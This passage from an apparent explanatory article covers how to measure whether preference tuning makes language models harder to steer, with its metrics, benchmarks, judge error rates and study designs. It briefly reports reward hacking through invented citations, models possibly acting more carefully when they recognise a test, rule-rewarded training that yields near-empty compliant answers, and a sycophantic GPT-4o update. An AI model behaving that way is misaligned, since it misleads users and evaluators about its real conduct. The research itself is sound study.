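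In their reinforcement learning, Fu and colleagues rewarded the model for getting the right number, whether or not it had avoided commas as instructed. The decline could help explain why some newer models follow instructions less well than older ones, but it would be a mistake to blame preference tuning for it, because nobody compared two answers during this training. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause a decline either. The Apertus developers included checkable instructions among the rewarded tasks, and the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 80.2% to 85.8% during that stage.

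### The missing experiment

A proper test would take one family of base models in at least three or four sizes and give each the same supervised fine-tuning. It would then tune every size on the same preference data, with several values of $\beta$, and run the same steering tests before and after preference tuning. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons would suit this better than online DPO, which would give each model different data. The steering tests should include requests that the preference data discouraged as well as ordinary format rules, and a recognition test should identify requests that the smaller models do not understand. Each combination of model size and $\beta$ needs several training runs to allow for chance.

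The researchers should report the result in odds as well as percentage points, because the two can disagree, as in the invented figures below.

| Parameters | Adherence before | Adherence after | Points lost | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70% | 65% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 8 billion | 85% | 78% | 7 | 1.6 |
| 70 billion | 95% | 88% | 7 | 2.6 |

Tuning reduced steerability by the same number of points in the two larger models. The largest model had the biggest reduction when measured by odds, although it is still the easiest to steer.

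A factor that is above 1 and rises with model size for most values of $\beta$ would confirm that the loss grows. The pattern should also remain when the researchers compare models that have drifted equally far from their starting points. If it disappears, the larger models had only drifted further under the same penalty, and a developer could correct for that with a stronger penalty. A factor above 1 that stays flat across sizes would support the critics' claim about tuning but not the claim that larger models lose more.

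The public Tülu 3 checkpoints could provide a first estimate, but only at the penalty strength the developers chose. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters to study invented references, and reports that they share one recipe. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, as the ups and downs in the Qwen3 scores suggest.

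## How to score steerability

A model can look easier or harder to steer after tuning, depending on the score. Suppose a model has two possible answers, A and B. Before tuning, it gives each half the time by default, and requests for either succeed 95% of the time. After tuning, it gives A 95% of the time by default, and requests succeed 99% of the time for A and 60% for B. Gain over default is the success rate of requests for an answer minus the rate at which the model gives that answer by default.

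| | Before tuning | After tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives B by default | 50% | 5% | −45 |
| Gives B when asked for B | 95% | 60% | −35 |
| Gain for B | 45 points | 55 points | +10 |
| Gives A by default | 50% | 95% | +45 |
| Gives A when asked for A | 95% | 99% | +4 |
| Gain for A | 45 points | 4 points | −41 |

After tuning, users who ask for B fail to get it 40% of the time, up from 5%. The gain for B still rose, but only because B's default share fell even further than its success rate. A researcher who reports only the gain will wrongly conclude that tuning made the model easier to steer toward B. The gain for A is misleading in the other direction, since it dropped to 4 points although the model almost always complies when asked for A.

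Success rates can mislead too. A tuned model that ignored every instruction would still score 95% on requests for A.

The default shares of A and B add up to 100%, so the default cancels out when the two gains are added. The total is the sum of the two success rates minus 100, which falls from 90 points to 59. Hoscilowicz's comparison of prompts that encourage a behaviour with prompts that forbid it is a score of this kind. Such a score correctly shows a decline here, but not that the success rate fell only for people who wanted B. A study should therefore report the default, the success rate towards each side, and the gain.

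### Rules that a program can check

IFEval builds its prompts from 25 instruction templates, such as a limit on the number of sentences. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the test, reports accuracy by prompt and by instruction. A model that follows two of the three instructions in a prompt scores zero by prompt and 67% by instruction. Each measure also has a strict and a loose version.

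The test is now too easy. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80%. It introduces a replacement, IFBench, with 58 new rules, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT‑4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, attach rules to single sections of a document. One item asks for an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships whose history section must be in German, cover the event's origins and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. A program checks the language and the word count, and a judge model checks the content. (A German writer would normally use "Turnier". Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their system checks a task's rules against one another.)

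Model rankings depend heavily on the format. GPT‑5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when rules applied to single sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole answer. The much weaker GPT‑5 nano scored only 0.59 on single-section rules but matched GPT‑5.5 at 0.71 on whole-answer rules. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT‑5.5, scored slightly lower than GPT‑5.5 on both, at 0.94 and 0.66.

### Viewpoints and personas

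Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far a prompt moves a model along traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. In one item, the system prompt gives the model principles to abide by, including "It's important to do a thorough job in your work". The user then asks whether the model would say that it takes a haphazard approach to tasks. The researchers also ran the test with principles that point the other way. Their steerability index for the positive direction is

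$$\gamma_k^{+}=\frac{W(p,\hat p^{+})-W(p_k^{+},\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

- $p$ is the distribution that describes the model's default answers, and $p_k^{+}$ is the distribution after $k$ steering statements.
- $\hat p^{+}$ and $\hat p^{-}$ describe a model that always answers in the positive or the negative direction.
- $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

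If we reduce each distribution to a single percentage, this index is the gain over default, so steerability towards B in the opening example would rise from 0.45 to 0.55. Miehling and colleagues also publish the defaults, to keep readers from misreading such a rise.

In their results, one steering statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative one. The model may have resisted positive steering, or its default may have been so close to the positive end that it had little room to move. Liu and colleagues scored the raw share of statements that took the requested side, so their percentages are not comparable with these indices.

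*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 pairs of Reddit communities with opposing outlooks. In a typical item, the prompt contains 12 sample answers reflecting the outlook of either r/linux or r/windows, followed by a multiple-choice question whose correct answer depends on the community. The best models scored about 65%, compared with 81% for people. The comparison favors people because they chose between two options, while the paper's sample question for models has at least three.

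Most models did best when the prompt included sample answers on the same topic as the question, but the two Claude models did best when it only named the community. A test that allowed only one way of steering would have underrated one group or the other. A viewpoint test also needs a recognition test like Dierking and colleagues', to check whether the model can identify what Linux users, for example, think.

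### Graded style requests and the goal space

Many requests are a matter of degree. A user may want an email slightly more formal but no longer, and a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a near miss from a reply that doubles the length. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, handle this by treating every text as a point in a "goal space", where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and measures one attribute. They used reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and computed each with a simple formula. Reading difficulty, for instance, depends on words per sentence and syllables per word.

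Let $z_0$ be the position of the original text, $z^{*}$ the position the user wants, and $\hat z$ the position of the model's rewrite. Steering error is the straight-line distance between what the user wanted and what the model produced:

$$\text{steering error}=\lVert z^{*}-\hat z\rVert_2$$

Chang and colleagues average this over original texts and goals that they sample as evenly as possible from the whole space. They also split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. With $u=(z^{*}-z_0)/\lVert z^{*}-z_0\rVert_2$ as the requested direction, the two parts are

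$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lvert (z^{*}-\hat z)\cdot u\rvert}{\lVert z^{*}-z_0\rVert_2}$$

$$\text{orthogonality}=\frac{\lVert (z^{*}-\hat z)-((z^{*}-\hat z)\cdot u)\,u\rVert_2}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert_2}$$

Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or undershot the requested change, as a share of that change. Orthogonality, the measure of side effects, is the share of the model's actual movement that was perpendicular to the requested change.

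For example, suppose a text scores (0.3, 0.4) on reading difficulty and formality. The user wants it harder to read but equally formal, at (0.7, 0.4). The table compares three possible rewrites.

| Rewrite | Position | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to read, but also more formal | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Much too hard to read | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
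| Unchanged copy | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

For the rewrite that became more formal, the remaining gap is $(0.7-0.6,\;0.4-0.7)=(0.1,-0.3)$, whose length is 0.32. The 0.1 lies along the requested direction, and dividing it by the requested change of 0.4 gives 0.25. The 0.3 is sideways, and dividing it by the distance the text actually moved, 0.42, gives 0.71. The first two rewrites have almost the same steering error but would annoy the user for different reasons. The unchanged copy has no side effects at all, so orthogonality is misleading on its own. (Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero for a copy, and the table counts that as zero.)

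### What Chang and colleagues found

The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 goals, giving 2,048 rewriting requests. A typical request asked the model to make a text "longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". Adding "slightly" or "much" indicated the size of the change, and the scoring grouped changes into the same broad bands so that it did not penalise models for the requests' vague wording.

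The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT‑4.1, compared with 0.770 for positions chosen at random. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size: miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved. The best median orthogonality of any model was 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families showed much the same pattern.

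Models had particular trouble with requests to separate attributes that usually go together in ordinary writing, such as difficulty and formality. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when asked to raise or lower both, and 0.535 when asked to raise one and lower the other.

Part of the orthogonality score may not reflect side effects in the everyday sense. Each request in the main test named three attributes. If a user asks for equal increases in two attributes and the model delivers only one, orthogonality is again 0.71, although nothing the user wanted to keep has changed. In a separate analysis of requests that mentioned difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to raise formality as well, which is cleaner evidence of side effects.

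Rewording the prompt did little to help. Chang and colleagues tried telling Llama 3.1 8B to change nothing else, suggesting specific edits, and asking it to plan first. Suggesting edits without the warning to change nothing else cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every wording.

Their explanation is that the model can produce good rewrites but seldom does. When they generated four rewrites per request and kept the best, the 8B model's median error fell to 0.404, lower than that of any model with one try. Each further doubling of the number of tries cut the median error by at most 0.031. A more detailed request specifies how much to change an attribute, but it doesn't reliably stop the model from changing others that it usually changes along with it.

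The formulas may also be partly responsible. The formality formula gives higher scores, roughly, to text with a higher proportion of nouns and fewer pronouns, which few people have in mind when they ask for "more formal" text.

Reinforcement learning on the score itself worked better. In a simpler test, where the user asked to change one of two attributes, it cut the 8B model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119. The best of 128 tries by the model before this training had an average error of 0.210. The model copied the original text in 13% of cases before the training and in none afterwards.

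Chang and colleagues also report that the gap in side effects between easy and awkward pairings almost disappeared, but this was mainly because easy pairings got worse. Orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on easy pairings and barely changed on awkward ones, from 0.330 to 0.317.

The researchers didn't compare base models with tuned ones, so their results don't show that preference tuning caused the side effects. They do show that a developer can increase steerability by rewarding it directly.

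### Standing instructions over many turns

A model has to keep following custom instructions throughout a conversation. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. In a typical one, the user begins with a rule such as "Don't use any pronouns" and then asks everyday questions that suit an invented person's job and interests. The rules came from real chats, and the researchers discarded any that small models usually followed without being told to. This keeps default rates low, so success and gain should be close.

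Across 11 models, accuracy with a single rule fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost 25% and 40% in those two harder settings. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level. The models could evidently follow such rules, but they did so less reliably as more turns passed after the rule was given.

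*AdvancedIF* (2025) tests instructions in a system prompt (507 prompts) separately from instructions carried over from earlier turns (736 prompts). Experts wrote both the prompts and the marking criteria, which makes the test expensive to extend.

### How scores go wrong

An overly strict scorer can make a trivial change look like a collapse, as with GPT‑4's capital letters in 2023. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of an answer that puts correctly formatted data after the words "Sure, here is the answer:". Strict scoring fails this answer, while loose scoring passes it because it also tries the answer without its first or last line. But if the user had asked for the data and nothing else, the loose score would hide a real failure. Reporting both scores shows how much the result depends on the scorer's strictness.

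Models can also follow a rule but do the task worse. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with rewards for following checkable rules, using Pyatkin and colleagues' public training set. The model's IFBench score rose from 27% to 43%, but its AdvancedIF score fell from 39.2% to 37.4%. Its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some answers contained little more than the required words. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a milder effect when they trained Tülu 3 8B the same way. That model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Scoring steerability therefore requires checking that the answer is still useful.

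Judge models make errors of their own. Canaverde and colleagues tested four judges on answers written deliberately to keep or break a rule. The judges wrongly failed 9–15% of the compliant answers but missed fewer than 2% of the violations. The judge they chose, GPT‑oss‑120B, passed 88.3% of compliant answers and 0.7% of violations. With that judge, a true fall from 95% to 60% would appear as a fall from 84% to 53%. If the error rates are known, one can correct the score:

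$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}-0.007}{0.883-0.007}$$

The judge's errors compound when an answer must satisfy several rules. With three rules and independent errors, a model that never broke a rule would score only about 69% ($0.883^3$). Some of the low accuracy on three-rule conversations may come from the judge. But a constant error rate could not explain a decline in accuracy over a conversation in which the rules stay the same.

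A more serious problem is that the judge may favour one version. Developers tune judge models on preferences too, so the same tuning that leads a model to write a mild review when asked for a harsh one may lead the judge to rate that review as harsh. *STEER-BENCH* took its answer key from GPT‑4o and warns that this may favour models that resemble GPT‑4o. Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, but Miehling and colleagues caution that they may be a poor guide to what a model writes freely. Formulas can be unreliable too. Those used by Chang and colleagues agreed with a small judge model on 84% of pairs for length but only 73% for formality and reading difficulty. In one case, the formula rated a slangy rewrite as harder to read than the original because filler words had made its sentences longer.

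Material from published tests ends up in training data. Developers often generate training examples from IFEval's list of rules, and Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the much lower scores on IFBench that most models have overfitted to IFEval. This biases comparisons between versions in favour of the newer one, which may have been trained on more of these examples. A tester can reduce the bias by keeping some instructions private and replacing them regularly.

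A model may also recognise a test and take more care than it would with an ordinary user. For example, a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe with no repeated words doesn't look much like everyday use. One way to check is to give the same instruction in an artificial prompt and in a realistic conversation, then compare how well the model follows it.

Taking instructions from real chats makes a test look natural, but the test then reflects the habits of the people who wrote them. Chang and colleagues point out that users often ask for text that is "more formal and longer" and rarely for text that is more formal but shorter. Filtering can narrow the selection further. Canaverde and colleagues dropped rules that their judges often disagreed on. This makes the scores more reliable but probably removes many requests about taste and tone. A test without such requests could miss the losses that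 critics of preference tuning expect.

### A minimal battery for custom instructions

A small test of custom instructions could use eight pairs of opposites to measure how well a model can be steered in each direction. The pairs below mix common requests with ones that annotators probably saw less often or liked less.

| Instruction | Opposite | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in fewer than 60 words | Reply in more than 300 words | Program |
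| Never use bullet points | Put every answer in bullet points | Program |
| Never use em dashes | Use an em dash in every reply | Program |
| Never end with a question | End every reply with a question | Program |
| Be blunt about my mistakes | Be gentle about my mistakes | Judge |
| Write formally | Write in slang | Judge |
| Argue for planning ahead | Argue for keeping options open | Judge |
| Answer as a gloomy night watchman | Answer as a cheerful tour guide | Judge |

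Ten scripted conversations of 20 user messages each would be enough to show whether adherence fades. In each message, the user shares a draft or a plan and asks for comments, so that every instruction in the table applies. Every model receives the same user messages, although the earlier replies in the conversation will differ between models.

The wording of each instruction should vary, because *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models and found that they often fail on slightly altered versions of a prompt. Running ten scripts with three wordings of each instruction and two samples per wording gives 60 conversations per instruction. The tester also needs 60 conversations with no instruction, to measure the default, and 60 with three compatible instructions at once. People rarely save just one instruction, and *When Instructions Multiply*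 (2025) found that adherence falls as instructions accumulate. The total is 1,080 conversations and 21,600 replies per model version.

With 60 independent conversations, a tester can measure a 90% success rate for one instruction at one turn to within about 8 points either way. Conversations that share a script are not fully independent, so the real margin is wider. The battery would easily detect a drop from 95% to 60% on a single instruction, but not a drop from 95% to 92%. To detect small changes, the tester would have to pool results across instructions or write more scripts.

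To test ChatGPT or Claude as people use them, the tester should enter the instructions in the product's own settings, because the company may add its own words around the user's text. After the last message, the tester should ask the model to repeat its instructions. A model that repeats a rule correctly has not lost track of it, so any failures to follow it need another explanation. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) examines whether models that can repeat their instructions still break them.

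The results should include:

- the default rate, the success rate towards each side and the gain, for each pair separately;
- success at the first and last turns, and the share of conversations with at least one failure, a measure that *PersistBench* (2026) uses for errors in handling stored memories;
- strict and loose scores for the checkable rules;
- the judge's error rates on a sample that people have also marked, measured separately for each model version;
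- the usefulness of the answers, and any change in attributes that the instruction did not mention, such as length or warmth.

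## How to separate the effect of tuning from a change in users

Suppose a chat model satisfies 95% of simple instructions and 70% of demanding ones, and its replacement satisfies 96% and 74%. The replacement is better at both, but if demanding instructions grow from 50% to 80% of requests, average adherence falls from 82.5% to 78.4%. A company that tracked only the average would think the update had made the model worse.

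### Splitting the fall into two parts

The average fell by 4.1 points, from 82.5% to 78.4%. If the mix of requests had stayed the same, the new model would have raised the average by 2.5 points, to 85.0%. The change in the mix then lowered it by 6.6 points, to 78.4%.

The same split works for any number of request types. Let $w_k$ be the share of requests that are of type $k$, and $a_k$ the adherence on that type:

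$$\Delta A=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^{\text{old}}\,(a_k^{\text{new}}-a_k^{\text{old}})}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\sum_k (w_k^{\text{new}}-w_k^{\text{old}})\,a_k^{\text{new}}}_{\text{user mix}}$$

The split depends on which change is applied first. Changing the mix first gives −7.5 points for the users and +3.4 for the model, because the new model improves most on demanding requests, which are more common in the new mix. Both splits are correct. The +2.5 is the effect the update would have had on the old users, and the +3.4 is its effect on the current ones. A study should report both effects, especially if they have opposite signs, which would mean that the update helped one group and hurt the other.

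"Model" in this formula covers everything that changed between the versions, including the base model and the system prompt, so the formula alone can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The table lists five study designs for doing that, from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it isolates | Main assumption | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored prompts | The effect of swapping versions on those prompts | People would send both versions the same prompts | Anyone, while both versions are available |
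| Reweighting to a fixed user mix | The change in adherence within each type of request | Requests of one type are equally hard in both periods | Developers, or outsiders with public chat logs |
| Following the same users | The change for people who stayed | Their habits and standards stay the same | Developers, or outsiders with public chat logs |
| Random assignment of users to versions | The whole effect of a version, including how people adapt to it | The trial lasts long enough for people to adapt | Developers |
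| Keeping back a model that skips the preference stage | The effect of preference tuning | The rest of the training is identical | Developers, or anyone for open models with published stages |

### Why old prompts favour the old model

A replay holds the user mix fixed by sending the same prompts to both versions, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT‑4 in 2023. Its weakness is that people write prompts for the model they have. Suppose a user has learned that the old model overshoots word limits by a third, so she asks for 150 words when she wants 200. A new model that writes exactly 150 words scores perfectly on adherence, but its reply is shorter than she wanted. She has probably also stopped asking for things that never worked, so her stored prompts are mostly ones the old model could handle.

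The bias is worse if a developer keeps only prompts that the old version passed. Suppose both versions pass 90% of prompts and fail at random. On the saved prompts, the old version has a perfect record and the new one passes 90%, so the new version looks ten points worse even though the two are equally good. Running the old version again, instead of relying on its stored results, removes this error.

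Chat logs suggest that people do form such habits. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. Regular users kept bringing new tasks, but most settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations.

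These habits weakened when users changed models. After 246 people moved from GPT‑3.5 to GPT‑4, their phrasing became about as varied as in a new user's first conversations. They chose to switch, so a willingness to experiment could explain both the switch and the more varied phrasing.

OpenAI also warns in its GPT‑4.1 guide, quoted in *Prompt Migration* (2025), that prompts written for other models may not work immediately. But the problem is not universal. In a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite described in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved on the original prompt.

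### An experiment that crossed prompts and models

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) used image generators to measure how much prompt adaptation matters. They gave each of 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL‑E 2, the newer DALL‑E 3, or DALL‑E 3 with a language model rewriting the prompts, without saying which. To encourage effort, they paid the top fifth of participants a bonus worth twice the basic payment.

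The researchers later took the prompts users had written for each of the first two systems and ran them through both systems. They generated ten images per prompt and scored how similar each image was to the target, using numerical descriptions produced by a neural network. The table shows the average score relative to DALL‑E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | On DALL‑E 2 | On DALL‑E 3 | Gain from the newer model |
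|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL‑E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL‑E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 | 0.0144 |

People using DALL‑E 3 did better by 0.0164, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The better model accounts for 0.0084 of that and better prompts for 0.0079 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Replaying old prompts on the new model would therefore have shown only about half the improvement that users got.

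The new prompts were 24% longer, but on the old model they produced a gain of only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. The extra detail helped only with the new model, which could use it. Replaying the new prompts would have given an estimated model effect of 0.0144, so the choice of prompts alone changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

The experiment tested one upgrade of an image generator in a session of under half an hour. The share due to prompting could be quite different for a chat model, especially between two recent versions that respond to prompts in similar ways.

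A chat version could use the same two-by-two design. Researchers would assign people at random to the old or the new model and give everyone the same tasks, such as getting a blunt review of a poem in under 120 words with no bullet points. After some practice, each person would submit a final prompt. The researchers would then run every final prompt on both models.

Evaluators should score the answers against the brief, not the wording of the prompt. Otherwise, when the user asks for 150 words to get 200, the old model's 200-word answer would count as a failure and the new model's 150-word answer as a success, even though only the old model gave her the length she wanted. The invented results below show why all four cells matter.

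| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for the old model | 88% | 87% |
| Prompts written for the new model | 84% | 92% |

Replaying the old prompts shows a loss of one point, while replaying the new ones shows a gain of eight. People who adapt their prompts go from 88% to 92%. A company whose software uses a fixed prompt drops from 88% to 87% until somebody rewrites it, so its complaint would also be accurate.

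Random assignment is essential because different people wrote the 2023 and 2026 prompts. Crossing the two sets would mix adaptation with the change in who uses the product.

### Reweighting to a fixed user mix

Reweighting uses ordinary traffic, so the prompts are the ones people sent to each version. The researcher sorts each period's requests into types, measures adherence within each type, and averages the results using one set of weights for both periods. In the opening example, using the old period's weights gives 82.5% for the old model and 85.0% for the new one, which recovers the 2.5-point increase.

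The types have to capture whatever makes a request hard. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta samples chat traffic for training, and its list is a reasonable start: language, region, the user's purpose, conversation length and prompt difficulty. A study of steerability should add the number of instructions and whether they ask for something unusual.

Even with good categories, reweighting can miss changes in the requests within a category. Suppose that "demanding" requests contain three instructions at first and five later. The old model follows each instruction 89% of the time and the new one 90.5%, with independent failures. The old model then satisfies 70% of the three-instruction requests ($0.89^3$), and the new one would satisfy 74% of them ($0.905^3$). But the new model receives five-instruction requests and satisfies only 61% of those ($0.905^5$).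 Reweighting by category would therefore show a loss of nine or ten points even though the model had improved.

Reweighting also fails for new types of request. If users couldn't send images to the old model, for example, there is no old score to compare with, and the analyst has to leave those requests out.

### Following the same users over time

A panel of the same people removes the effect of newcomers, but the people themselves can still change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that such changes can be large. They used Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Many of the models were dated snapshots or had published weights, so visitors repeatedly compared the same pairs of unchanged models.

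The researchers analysed 1.26 million votes on such pairs between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among voters they could follow for at least a month, it rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also became stricter, with a person's first vote 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later it was cast.

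Users sending harder prompts over time could also explain the trend. Controlling for language, code, mathematics and seven labels of difficulty lowered it only to 1.63 points a month, and on easy, single-message English prompts it was still 1.30 points a month. But the log has no text, so the researchers could not count the instructions in each prompt. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

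This is the best evidence so far that complaints can increase even when a model doesn't change. If a company's ratings drifted as fast as these votes, the share of answers rejected by a panel of loyal users would rise by about 5.7 points after three months with the same model. But the votes measure general dissatisfaction, so we can't tell from them how much of it was about ignored instructions.

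Unchanged models also make it possible to correct for the drift. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the votes on pairs that did. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same by sending a small share of conversations to a frozen older model. If rejections rise by 5 points for the new version and by 5.7 for the frozen one, the corrected change for the new version is a fall of 0.7 points.

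A second remedy is to ask users to compare two answers, because their choices can stay stable even when their standards change. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

### Assigning users to versions at random

Randomly assigning users to versions makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Meta tests its chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger this way. According to Nie and colleagues, it usually gives a new version to 10% of traffic and the current version to another 10%, and compares them for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement.

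Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, Meta's reward model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but in the trial the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Random assignment revealed this decline, whereas a replay scored by that reward model would have favored the new version.

But a trial that measures engagement can miss a change in adherence to instructions. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update looked good because it similarly didn't measure the problem. A week may also be too short. If people start experimenting with their phrasing after a switch, as the WildChat users did, the first week is a poor guide to the third month.

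Outside these trials, Meta also measured how often its characters broke their written instructions. In chats where staff and experts mildly challenged the model, the rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Preference data played a large part in this training, so the result counts against the idea that repeated tuning must make each version harder to steer. But annotators had also marked violations and rewritten bad answers, so the training directly rewarded following instructions. The scores came from live conversations, and differences between the testers' chats may explain part of the drop. Version 7 scored 84.8% on IFEval's checkable rules, compared with 87.5% for Meta's baseline, Llama 3 70B.

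A randomised trial measures the whole effect of a new version, including people's adaptation to it. To separate that adaptation from the change in the model, the developer can run prompts from both groups on both versions, which gives the two-by-two table for real users.

### Keeping back a model without the preference stage

Even when users are assigned at random, the old and new versions can differ in more than preference tuning. To isolate its effect, the developer has to train a second copy of the new version that skips the preference stage but is otherwise identical, then randomly assign users to the two copies. Any later stages, such as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, should run on both copies. If they run only on the full version, the measured difference will include their effects as well as those of preference tuning.

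Meta has come close to this. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three models that differed only in the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) given to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. They assigned users to the models at random, with at least a million prompts for each model. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

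The models' tone became more positive and bubbly, and over-optimisation produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Average helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts grew. These differences come from the training signal, since nothing else differed between the groups. All three models also trained on annotators' preferences, so the experiment isolates the effect of one kind of feedback, not the whole preference stage. A steering test on the same three models would show whether the bubbly tone was only a new default or also harder to turn off.

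The question about successive versions needs a held-back copy of each version. Let $F$ be the adherence of the full model and $H$ that of the copy without preference tuning. The change in what tuning contributes is

$$(F_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{new}})-(F_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the old version scores 88% with preference tuning and 80% without it, and the new version scores 92% and 90%. Tuning raises the old version's score by 8 points and the new version's by 2, so its contribution has shrunk by 6 points even though the tuned model's score has risen by 4. Tuning therefore improves steerability less than it used to, but it doesn't make the new version harder to steer. It would do that only if $F_{\text{new}}$ were lower than $H_{\text{new}}$.

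Few developers will want to give the public a model that is missing much of its training. They could keep the safety training in both copies, or limit the trial to staff and volunteers. Volunteers differ from ordinary users, but randomly assigning them to the two copies still gives a fair comparison for that group.

### When users change the model

OpenAI and Meta have both used reactions from users in training, so a change in the mix of users can affect adherence in two ways. It changes the requests, which the opening formula counts as user mix. It can also change the ratings used in tuning, and therefore the model, which the formula counts as a model effect. A report could be right to attribute a drop in adherence to the model even if a change in users originally caused it.

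The people who give feedback may also differ from users in general. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and that hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who wants a table in a strict format has little influence on such a signal. The mix of raters could therefore change while the mix of users stayed the same.

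Some evidence suggests that the date of the feedback matters. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on all of Meta's comparisons up to various dates. The September 2024 model picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.5% of December's (guessing would get 50%). Adding the newer data raised the December figure to 74.2%. The annotators' guidelines had barely changed, but the conversations and the models that wrote the answers had, so a change in taste does not explain the whole drop.

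The direct test is to tune two copies of one checkpoint, one on feedback from early users and the other on feedback from late users. Both runs should use the same amount of data and the same settings, and the researchers should repeat each run several times. If the model tuned on late feedback follows instructions less reliably, the change in users has made the model less steerable through its effect on tuning.

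Stored ratings show what happened in practice, but early and late users rated different answers to different prompts. To find out whether a difference in ratings comes from the users themselves, the developer can ask both groups to judge the same answers today. However, early users may have changed since they joined. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies such change by training a model on a person's answers from one session and testing whether its errors grow in later sessions.

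Meta has run half of the early-and-late test, varying the prompts but not the raters. It tuned the same checkpoint separately on prompts from the latest version's traffic and from earlier versions' traffic. The outcome was again engagement. In a trial with users, depth of engagement was 10.6% higher with the model tuned on the newer prompts.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) varied the raters instead. Models tuned on women's feedback produced less toxic text than models tuned on men's, and models tuned on liberals' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives'. The effects were small and appeared only in the quality being rated. The missing test would use the same design to compare models tuned on feedback from early and late users, measuring steerability instead of toxicity.

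If late feedback reduces steerability, the developer can change whose feedback counts. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects or weights feedback to correct for who gives it. The Arena results suggest that the developer should also rely more on comparisons than on thumbs-up clicks, because a rising standard affects a rating of a single answer more than a choice between two.

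### Checking which model is answering

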